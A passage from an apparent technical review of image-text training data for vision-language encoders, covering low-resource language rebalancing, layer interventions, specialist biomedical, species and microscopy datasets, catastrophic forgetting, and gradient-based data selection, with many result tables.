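Languages are the best available stand-in for rare subjects, because WebLI-100B's builders know roughly how much of each language they have. Seven low-resource languages make up 0.8% of its pages, from Hindi at 0.267% to Maori at 0.001%. The team raised each to 1% of the training pairs by repeating them, and measured how often the middle-sized model failed to match pictures with captions:

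| Dataset | Low-resource, natural mix | Low-resource, raised to 1% | Other languages, natural mix | Other languages, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 87.7% | 78.8% | 55.5% | 56.2% |
| 10 billion | 77.1% | 72.0% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 100 billion | 75.0% | 70.1% | 45.4% | 45.8% |

Training on 10 billion rebalanced image-text pairs gave better results on the low-resource languages than training on 100 billion pairs in their natural mix. Rebalancing lowered scores on the other languages by less than a point.

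Repetition has limits, though. Maori pairs make up only 0.001% of the full crawl, or about a million pairs, so the model must train on each about 1,000 times to raise their share of training to 1%. The error in finding a picture from its Maori caption fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. Without rebalancing, the tenfold larger crawl left the largest model's error at about 99.5%.

Newer models still perform much better in some languages than in others. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 on finding the right caption for a picture. MetaCLIP 2 averaged 78.1% in six widely used languages, including English and Korean, and 44.1% in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. SigLIP 2 averaged 63.3% and 21.7%.

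To locate the failure in MetaCLIP 2, they intervened inside the text encoder, which processes a caption through 24 layers:

1. They ran a Swahili caption through the encoder and stopped three layers before the end.
2. They replaced the internal vector that becomes the caption's final vector with the one from the same caption in English.
3. They let the last three layers run as usual.

Accuracy in Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as with English captions (69.4%). Using the vector of an unrelated English caption instead lowered the average over the five languages from 44.1% to 7.7%, so the gain came from the caption's meaning and not from English as such. The picture vectors never changed, so they already held most of what the Swahili test needed.

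This is the missing-name problem again, and it has a simpler remedy than a larger crawl. Han and colleagues retrained only the first four layers, using no pictures, on a million captions translated into the other ten languages in their study. The five-language average rose from 44.1% to 53.7%. For SigLIP 2, where they retrained three layers, it rose from 21.7% to 38.8%. They do not settle why the encoders fail. A language's share of WebLI-100B correlates with how far its captions drift from their English equivalents, but that comparison covers only ten languages, and rarer languages may also have worse text.

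### What another tenfold increase would take

A dataset of a trillion pairs would be much larger than the known public supply. Gadre and colleagues extracted 88 billion image addresses from Common Crawl, which would give about 37 billion pictures at their 42% download rate. The WebLI-100B team notes that Common Crawl now holds more than 250 billion pages, but it captures many pages repeatedly, so the number of distinct pictures is presumably much lower. Only a company with its own crawl of the web could realistically try to build such a dataset.

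Even the addresses already on public lists yield fewer usable pictures than their number suggests. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tried about 372 million DataComp addresses in April 2026. They could still download 76.1%, more than a steady loss of 15% a year would predict, so the decay has probably slowed. But only 39.6% gave usable images, mostly because many were too small for training image generators, though a contrastive model could use some of those. Servers refused 6.5% of requests, and another 6.4% failed because the picture was gone.

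English image-text data may run out before data in other languages. Chuang and colleagues selected about 5 billion pairs for MetaCLIP 2, about 2 billion of them English, and they expect English web data to be exhausted soon. Collections in other languages have more room to grow. *DanQing* (2026), which presents a new Chinese dataset, reports that Chinese collections still lag behind English ones in size and quality.

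The computing looks affordable for a large developer. *Clipstral* (2026) describes an encoder that the French company Mistral trained on a pool of 7.6 billion pairs for 6.1 days on 512 GPUs, or about 75,000 GPU-hours. The encoder processed about 55 billion pairs, counting repeats, at roughly 150,000 pairs per step for 370,000 steps. Training the same model once on each of a trillion pairs would take 18 times as long, about 110 days on the same machines. The trillion pairs would need about 25 petabytes of storage if each picture took up the same space on average as in LAION-400M.

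Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-billion experiment or published a larger one in 2026. Google hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't investigate the odd country-guessing result. Chuang and colleagues say that going from 10 to 100 billion pairs gave mixed English results, and suggest that WebLI would be hard to scale further.

Crawling is also an inefficient way to collect pictures for an expert field. If pathology makes up the same share of the web as of LAION-5B, about one pair in 180,000, a developer would have to collect 90 billion pairs to get 500,000 slides. Many of those slides would have captions that don't name the disease.

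## What happens when expert image-text data is collected on purpose?

Several groups have collected image-text data from specialists' journal articles, species databases and laboratory archives instead of crawling the web. Models trained on these collections beat general ones on most tests in their field, by margins ranging from about 3 points on satellite scenes to more than 60 on some microscope images. But several of the models became much worse at everyday pictures.

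### From a journal article to image-text pairs

PubMed Central distributes its open-access articles as structured files that mark every figure, caption and mention of a figure. To build BIOMEDICA, Lozano and colleagues used the image file names in these files to match each image to its caption, then collected every paragraph that links to the figure. The median caption has 64 tokens and the median citing paragraph has 338, so most of the detail is in text too long for CLIP's 77-token window. BiomedCLIP, an earlier medical model, was trained on PMC-15M, which has 15 million pairs from 3 million articles in the same archive.

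Neither dataset splits figures into panels. A medical figure is often a grid of different images, such as a scan, a biopsy and a bar chart, with one caption for all of them. Shrinking a three-by-three grid to CLIP's input size of 224 by 224 pixels leaves about 75 by 75 pixels for each panel.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MedPMC*, describe a pipeline that does split them. It started from 6.1 million articles:

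1. Keep the articles whose licences allow reuse and redistribution. This left 5.1 million.
2. Have a text classifier read each caption and the sentences that cite the figure, and drop figures that don't sound medical. This left 3.7 million figures, and the team had to download only those.
3. Have an image classifier pick out the figures with several panels. There were 3.1 million.
4. Have a detector draw a box around each panel. This gave 29 million panels, about nine per figure.
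5. Give a small vision-language model the figure, its panels and the full caption, and have it write one caption per panel. Drop the panels of any figure where the two counts differ. This left 12.5 million.
6. Have another image classifier drop the charts and diagrams. This left 7.3 million panels.

The final dataset also includes the 3.1 million whole figures and 0.6 million single-panel ones, bringing the total to about 11 million pairs. Step 5 was the weakest. It lost more than half of the panels, and its captions scored 81 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators' captions.

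*BioLoom* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) replaced most of these steps with one request to a commercial model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was given the whole figure, its caption and up to two paragraphs that cite the figure. It returned a box for each panel, a description of what is visible there, and a caption that adds relevant context from the article. The dataset has 52.4 million pairs, three quarters of them panels.

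### Does cleaning matter more than size?

In BIOMEDICA, 57% of the images are plots and charts. To sort the images, Lozano and colleagues computed a vector for each one with DINOv2, grouped them into 2,000 clusters, and had seven specialists label the clusters. Each image took its cluster's label, so the specialists did not have to review all 24 million images individually.

They used the labels to test how much the charts matter. Starting from a general CLIP model, they continued training on different parts of the dataset, with roughly the same number of pairs processed each time. They then averaged the accuracy over 35 medical and biological tasks:

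| Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% |
| None (general model) | 41.2% |
| All 24 million pairs | 41.4% |
| 8.4 million pairs, topics balanced | 44.9% |
| 6.6 million pairs, charts and tables removed | 47.7% |

Training on the full dataset gained almost nothing over the general model. Removing the charts gained 6.5 points.

Baghbanzadeh, Fallahpour and colleagues built an even smaller, cleaner dataset, Open-PMC, in *Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data*. They extracted 16.7 million figures, kept the 880,000 whose captions contain medical keywords, split those into 3.9 million panels, and dropped the non-medical panels, leaving 2.2 million. GPT-4o split each caption into parts, and detectors matched the parts to the letters printed on the panels. A panel with no readable letter got the whole caption. A smaller model then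 summarised the sentences that cite the figure and added the summary to the text.

The Open-PMC paper compares its dataset with the larger PMC-15M and BIOMEDICA by matching images and texts on three test sets and counting how often the right answer is among the first 200 results. The averages are 17.0% for Open-PMC, 16.8% for PMC-15M and 13.9% for BIOMEDICA. The Open-PMC average appears to mix two models. Its microscopy scores match those the follow-up experiment gives for a model trained *without* the summaries, while its other scores belong to the model trained with them. The model trained with summaries averages 16.2%, slightly below PMC-15M. Open-PMC therefore doesn't clearly beat PMC-15M, but it comes close with about a seventh as many pairs.

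In that study, models trained on 792,000 panels split from figures scored 1.3 to 10.0 points higher on five radiology tests than a model trained on 792,000 unsplit figures. The largest gain was on pneumonia, from 63.6 to 73.6. The splitting software was trained mostly on radiology figures, so other fields might gain less.

At a larger scale, the same laboratory found almost no gain from splitting figures into panels. *Open-PMC-18M* (Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues, 2025) split 6 million figures from BIOMEDICA into 18 million medical panels. The retrieval average was 21.6% with the panels and 21.2% with the whole figures, compared with about 16.5% for PMC-15M. The most likely reason for the small gain is that every panel kept the caption of the entire figure, so a scan still came with text about the biopsy beside it. Most of the lead over PMC-15M must then come from something other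 than splitting, probably the removal of charts.

Yang and colleagues' results support this explanation, because each of their panels has its own text. They trained models on 25 million pairs of different kinds and averaged each model's accuracy over 67 tasks. Accuracy was 32.5% with whole figures alone, 40.2% with panels alone, and 49.4% with a mixture of the two. Adding chart-only figures back into the mixture lowered accuracy to 44.6%. The wording of the model-written panel captions affected retrieval but not classification.

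Kim and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained their model exactly as the BIOMEDICA model was trained, starting from the same general model, and changed only the data. Average accuracy over 26 tests rose by 7.1 points, with gains in 10 of 11 specialties. They also say their model learned from fewer than half as many pairs, 11 million against 24 million, but that may be wrong. The best BIOMEDICA model, which Baghbanzadeh and colleagues downloaded for their own tests, was trained on the filtered set of 6.6 million pairs. If Kim and colleagues compared their model with that one, theirs had more data.

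### How far the medical models get

Yang and colleagues put most of these models through the same 67 tasks, which they drew from 43 datasets in ten fields. Four of the fields are shown next to the overall average:

| Model | All ten fields | Tissue slides | Radiology | Skin | Cell smears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.4% | 29.0% | 38.2% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| OpenCLIP (general) | 37.9% | 41.0% | 64.9% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
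| BiomedCLIP | 42.2% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| BIOMEDICA, filtered | 43.6% | 51.3% | 60.9% | 43.8% | 9.0% |
| MedPMC | 48.8% | 59.5% | 55.6% | 45.5% | 38.2% |
| BioLoom | 56.8% | 62.6% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 45.6% |

On average, the general model scores 13.5 points above chance and BioLoom scores 32.5 points above chance. The gain is largest on skin and cell smears, where the general model does barely better than guessing, or worse than guessing. In radiology, no specialist model beats OpenCLIP. The web may have enough X-rays for a general model to do well on a test with two or three possible answers, and further training on journal figures seems to have degraded what the general model had learned.

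Little of BioLoom's lead comes from starting with a general pretrained image encoder. It scored 52.9% with a randomly initialised encoder. Starting from an encoder trained on DFN-2B's filtered web pairs added 3.9 points, and starting from DINOv2 added 2.0.

Yang and colleagues also ran a linear probe on 12 medical datasets. The frozen image encoder of the randomly initialised version averaged 84.45%, compared with 84.42% for an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet-21K's photographs. The 52 million biomedical pairs therefore produced image vectors about as useful for these tests as everyday photographs did, so the large zero-shot gains must come mainly from connecting pictures with the right names. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital with a few thousand labelled images might gain less from a specialist model than the zero-shot table suggests.

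Kim and colleagues also tested their image encoder in LLaVA-Med, an assistant that answers questions about medical images. They replaced its original encoder with their own and repeated its training. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 75.2% on recognising the type of scan and from 34.2% to 45.4% on diagnosis and grading. On 314 harder clinical questions, the gain was 1.9 points, well within the margin of error.

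### Photographs with a full taxonomic name

Biologists have an advantage over doctors, because every species already has a place in a standard hierarchy. BioCLIP uses this classification in its training captions. The caption for a photograph of a mountain hare may be the whole string "Animalia Chordata Mammalia Lagomorpha Leporidae *Lepus timidus*", the Latin name, the English name or a combination. Related species share most of the string, so what the model learns about one hare species carries over to others. The training set, TreeOfLife-10M, combines the online Encyclopedia of Life, photographs from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, and a collection of insect specimens. BioCLIP 2, which did much better than the assistants in Rayeed and colleagues' tests, uses the same approach with TreeOfLife-200M, a dataset with roughly twenty times as many images.

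The approach should help most with species the model has never trained on, since it may still recognize the genus. BioCLIP's test of this uses 400 rare species kept out of the training data. The model scores 38.1%, where chance is 0.25%.

Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, reached a higher score without a curated biological collection. They let search engines find the pictures:

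1. Take every entity below "animal" or "plant" in Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, together with its other names and its description. Do the same for other broad headings, such as food and buildings.
2. Drop the entities with few Wikipedia pages, and have a language model drop those that nobody can photograph.
3. For the popular entities, have language models write more specific searches, such as "wolf in the snow".
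4. Send all the searches to Bing, and some to Google, and save each image with the alt-text from its page.
5. During training, use the alt-text half of the time. Otherwise use the search term, another name or the description.

This produced EntityNet, with 33 million images, 10 million of them of living things. The search fees came to about $10,000. All four models in this table are the same size (ViT-B/16):

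| Model | Training images | iNaturalist (10,000 species, chance 0.01%) | Birds (200 species, chance 0.5%) | Rare species (400, chance 0.25%) | ImageNet (chance 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 9.2% | 56.1% | not tested | 68.3% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 15.3% | 79.0% | not tested | 73.5% |
| BioCLIP | 10.4 million | not tested | 78.1% | 38.1% | 18.6% |
| EntityNet | 33 million | 32.0% | 85.3% | 47.1% | 66.2% |

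BioCLIP has no iNaturalist score because it was trained on pictures from that site. The best general model in the study, which was much larger than the EntityNet model and trained on 5 billion image-text pairs, scored 25.1% on iNaturalist. The EntityNet model scored higher with a tiny fraction of the data and about 1/600 of the computing.

The 10 million images of living things are enough on their own for naming species. A smaller model (ViT-B/32) trained from scratch on only those images scored 28.6% on iNaturalist, while one trained on all 33 million scored 26.1%. The extra 22 million images of tools, buildings and food made the model slightly worse at naming species but raised its ImageNet score from 36.0% to 61.5%.

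More pictures of the right kind would probably help further. When Ging and colleagues repeatedly halved the whole dataset, iNaturalist accuracy fell from 26.1% to 20.1%, 13.2%, 7.3% and 2.8%. Each doubling of the data therefore added between 4 and 7 points, and the gains had not clearly begun to level off. Training was also shorter on the smaller sets, so the number of pictures doesn't explain all of the difference.

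The names themselves contribute less than the targeted search does. A model trained only on the alt-text of the same images still scored 22.9%.

The method can't cover the rarest subjects. Step 2 deliberately removes the least-known species, and Ging and colleagues found that search engines often return poor results for rare entities anyway. About 63,000 living entities remain, while biologists have described roughly two million species. The method also needs a public search engine that indexes the field's pictures, so Ging and colleagues don't expect it to work directly for medicine.

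### Cells and satellite images

Fluorescence microscopes show where a particular protein is in a cell by making it glow. Public archives such as the Human Protein Atlas hold millions of these pictures, but they come with labels and no captions. Ruan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MicroCLIP*, wrote the captions from the labels. Each label names a cell structure and a cell line, which is a strain of cells that laboratories keep growing. Every image gets three texts:

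- a plain one that names the structure and the cell line;
- a description of their biology, written by a language model from the names alone;
- a description of the glow and the shapes in that particular image, written by a vision-language model that was also given the label.

Each time the model trains on an image it gets one of these, the plain text half of the time. The training set has 2.5 million images in 2,032 categories. Ruan and colleagues started from a general CLIP model and trained for 55 hours on eight GPUs. They compared the result with five general models:

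| Test | Classes | Chance | Best general model | MicroCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images, familiar categories | 59 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 98.5% |
| Familiar structure and cell line in a new combination | 64 | 1.6% | 5.1% | 67.7% |
| New cell lines | 59 | 1.7% | 7.6% | 34.1% |
| New structure labels | 54 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 46.1% |
| Images from an outside collection | 13 | 7.7% | 22.5% | 36.5% |

The general models score close to chance on the first four tests. Current assistants do somewhat better. GPT-6 picked the right category from ten in 12 of 30 familiar cases and 10 of 30 new combinations, while guessing would average three out of 30.

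The most useful result is MicroCLIP's 67.7% on new combinations. Unlike an ordinary classifier, MicroCLIP can name a combination it never trained on, because its text encoder builds the name from two parts it has already learned. Training on the plain captions alone gave 56.5% on this test, and adding the two longer texts raised the score by about ten points.

Satellite archives have pictures but no text, so dataset builders have to get the text elsewhere. The SkyScript team, for example, took names from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers annotate, by matching coordinates. The gains are modest. In tests by Baltzi and colleagues, the specialist model GeoRSCLIP averaged 2.7 points more than the best general model. General models already recognise airports and harbours from above, so a specialist can add less here than it can with cell lines.

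### What a model forgets when it specialises

Most specialist models are general models trained further on specialist pictures. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, but each training step adjusts the weights to suit the new pictures and can overwrite what the model needed for the old ones.

BioCLIP is an extreme case of a model losing general ability when trained on expert data. Its training started from OpenAI's CLIP, and its ImageNet score fell from 68.3% to 18.6%. Its score for matching pictures with full-sentence captions fell from 52.1% to 0.8%. The training captions were all names of organisms, so nothing in training preserved the text encoder's ability to handle ordinary sentences.

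Ging and colleagues measured the exchange directly. They took a ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B and trained it further on EntityNet:

| Further training | iNaturalist | Birds | ImageNet | Matching pictures and captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 79.0% | 73.5% | 57.4% |
| All of EntityNet, 33 million images | 34.9% | 86.5% | 73.5% | 52.2% |
| Living things only, 10 million images | 42.7% | 90.3% | 51.4% | 34.8% |

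Training only on image-text pairs of living things raised the iNaturalist score by 7.8 points compared with training on the broader set, but lowered the ImageNet score by 22 points. That would suit a field biologist but be terrible for a general search engine. Including some everyday images in the training data prevents most of the drop on ImageNet.

Mixing general data with expert data can also help the specialist task. When Ruan and colleagues added about 610,000 general pairs to their microscopy data, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.1% on new cell lines and from 65.0% to 67.7% on new combinations, but fell on new structure labels.

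Another remedy needs no more training. Lozano and colleagues averaged the weights of the general model and the adapted one:

$$\theta = (1 - w)\,\theta_{\text{general}} + w\,\theta_{\text{adapted}}$$

Here $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. On chest X-rays the general model scored 60.9%, the adapted one 56.7% and the blend 71.5%. On skin lesions the general model scored 20.4%, the adapted one 55.8% and the blend 28.5%, so blending lost most of the gain from adaptation. The best $w$ evidently depends on the task, so someone has to choose it with labelled examples.

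### Choosing which medical pairs to train on

Training on a selected part of a specialist dataset saves computing and might also limit how much the model forgets. *CHIPS* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects image-text pairs by estimating how much each would improve the model on a particular set of tasks.

The estimate rests on the gradient, the direction in which training on a pair would move the model's weights. Let $u$ be the average gradient for a small sample from the target tasks, and $g_z$ the gradient for a candidate pair $z$. If the two point the same way, a step on $z$ also lowers the error on the target tasks. With $u = (3, 1)$, a pair with gradient $(2, 1)$ scores $6 + 1 = 7$ and is helpful, while one with gradient $(-1, 2)$ scores $-3 + 2 = -1$ and is slightly harmful. The full score is

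$$\text{score}(z) = \big(g_z^{\top} M^{-1} u\big)\; w_L(z)\; w_R(z)$$

The matrix $M$ corrects for directions in which the error curves sharply, where a step helps less than the slope alone suggests. It also accounts for how the pairs in a batch influence one another. Because computing all this for every weight would be too slow, Zhuang and colleagues use only the final layer of each encoder and the scale factor. On 100,000 pairs, the resulting ranking agreed well with one based on all the weights (rank correlation 0.83).

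The weight $w_L$ favours pairs the model can still learn from:

$$w_L = (1 - p)\,\big(1 + \sigma(-m)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right match, $m$ is the right match's lead over the closest wrong one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A pair with $p = 0.99$ and $m = 5$ gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with $p = 0.4$ and $m = -0.5$ gets 0.97. The weight $w_R$ is higher for pairs that resemble the target tasks, but it only ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, so it changes the ranking slightly without excluding any pair.

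They took a mid-sized MetaCLIP model and trained it on parts of BIOMEDICA, for five passes each time:

| Training data | 17 medical tests | General classification | General retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 53.2% | 29.2% |
| All 24 million pairs | 31.5% | 49.7% | 24.2% |
| Random 30% | 26.3% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| CHIPS, 30% | 30.0% | 46.3% | 26.1% |
| CHIPS, 10% | 27.0% | 47.9% | 25.7% |

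A selected 30% of Zhuang and colleagues' data produced about 81% of the full dataset's improvement over the starting model. That is a good result for 30% of the computing, and a random 30% produced only about a third of the improvement. Zhuang and colleagues say that the selected 30% matches the full dataset. It reaches 95% of the full dataset's score, but the starting model already had much of that score before any medical training.

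The CHIPS abstract also claims the smallest loss of general ability, but the table contradicts this. General classification fell by 6.8 points with CHIPS, 3.4 with the full dataset and 2.2 with a random 30%. The loss with CHIPS is about the same as with the other methods that select by gradient. It probably comes from choosing the pairs that shift the model most towards medicine.

Another reason for caution is that some individual scores are poor. On skin lesions, the model scored between 11.0% and 12.2% with the full dataset and with every selection from it, below the 14% expected by chance with seven classes. The advantage over random selection also shrinks as models get larger. At 10% of the data, it was 2.3 points for the model in the table and 0.3 for the largest one, although Zhuang and colleagues selected the largest model's data using the smaller model's scores instead of computing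 new ones.

CHIPS also needs labelled examples of the target tasks, 200 per task by default, and these came from the validation sets of the benchmarks used to evaluate it. A hospital that knows which diseases it wants to detect can legitimately do the same. But a disease left out of the target tasks contributes nothing to $u$, so its pairs rank high only if they happen to help with those tasks. A method like this could easily discard many of the rare cases that specialist collections exist to supply.

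### Where the specialist sources are skewed

Authors tend to publish the clearest or strangest example of a disease. Kim and colleagues warn that published figures may differ from routine images in their mix of cases, image quality and patients. In their own dataset, X-rays make up 15.1% of the radiology images, behind MRI at 31.7% and CT at 23.4%, although X-rays are the most common examination in ordinary hospital work.

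The difference between journal figures and clinical photographs doesn't always do harm. Kim and colleagues tested their model on 10,524 photographs of patients' skin from Yale's hospitals by searching for images that matched a written description. Their model returned a correct image in the first five results 11.7 percentage points more often than the BIOMEDICA model did. They also compared the hospital photographs with equal samples from four sources. The nearest match came from MedPMC for 51.5% of the photographs, compared with the 25% expected if all four sources had been equally close. The other three sources were standard public collections of skin photographs, so journal figures represent clinical photographs at least as well as those collections do.

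Yang and colleagues' retrieval tests gave less encouraging results for pictures that didn't come from journals. BioLoom found the right short caption for 66.8% of 15,000 figures from new articles, but for only 9.7% of 7,185 biomedical pictures from Flickr, although there were fewer captions to choose from. Vaguer captions on Flickr may explain some of the drop, and the change of source presumably explains the rest. MicroCLIP had a similar drop, from 98.5% on new images from its own archives to 36.5% on the outside collection.

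Species collections depend on who takes the pictures. Volunteers photograph what they come across and can recognise, so sites like iNaturalist have far more pictures from North America and Europe than from the tropics, where most species live, and far more of birds and flowers than of soil insects. iNaturalist's test pictures have the same skew, so a model's high score on them is weak evidence that it would do well on a beetle survey in the Congo. EntityNet has a different bias with a similar effect, because it ranks species by how many Wikipedia editions and sister sites have a page on them.

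Specialist datasets also have long tails. Ruan and colleagues applied MetaCLIP's rule for thinning out common entries to their microscopy categories, with a cap of 5,000 images. Each pass kept only 10.5% of the images, so a few categories must hold nearly all of the data. Balancing raised accuracy on new cell lines from 26.6% to 34.1% but did not help with new structure labels. On the outside collection, balancing helped more with a looser cap.

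Adding more images of the same kind didn't fix this either. Training on all of the microscopy data instead of a quarter of it raised accuracy on new combinations from 60.4% to 67.0%, but lowered it on new cell lines from 33.1% to 30.1% and on the outside collection from 40.9% to 37.3%. The added images came from the same archives, so the model may have learned more about how those laboratories take pictures than about cells.
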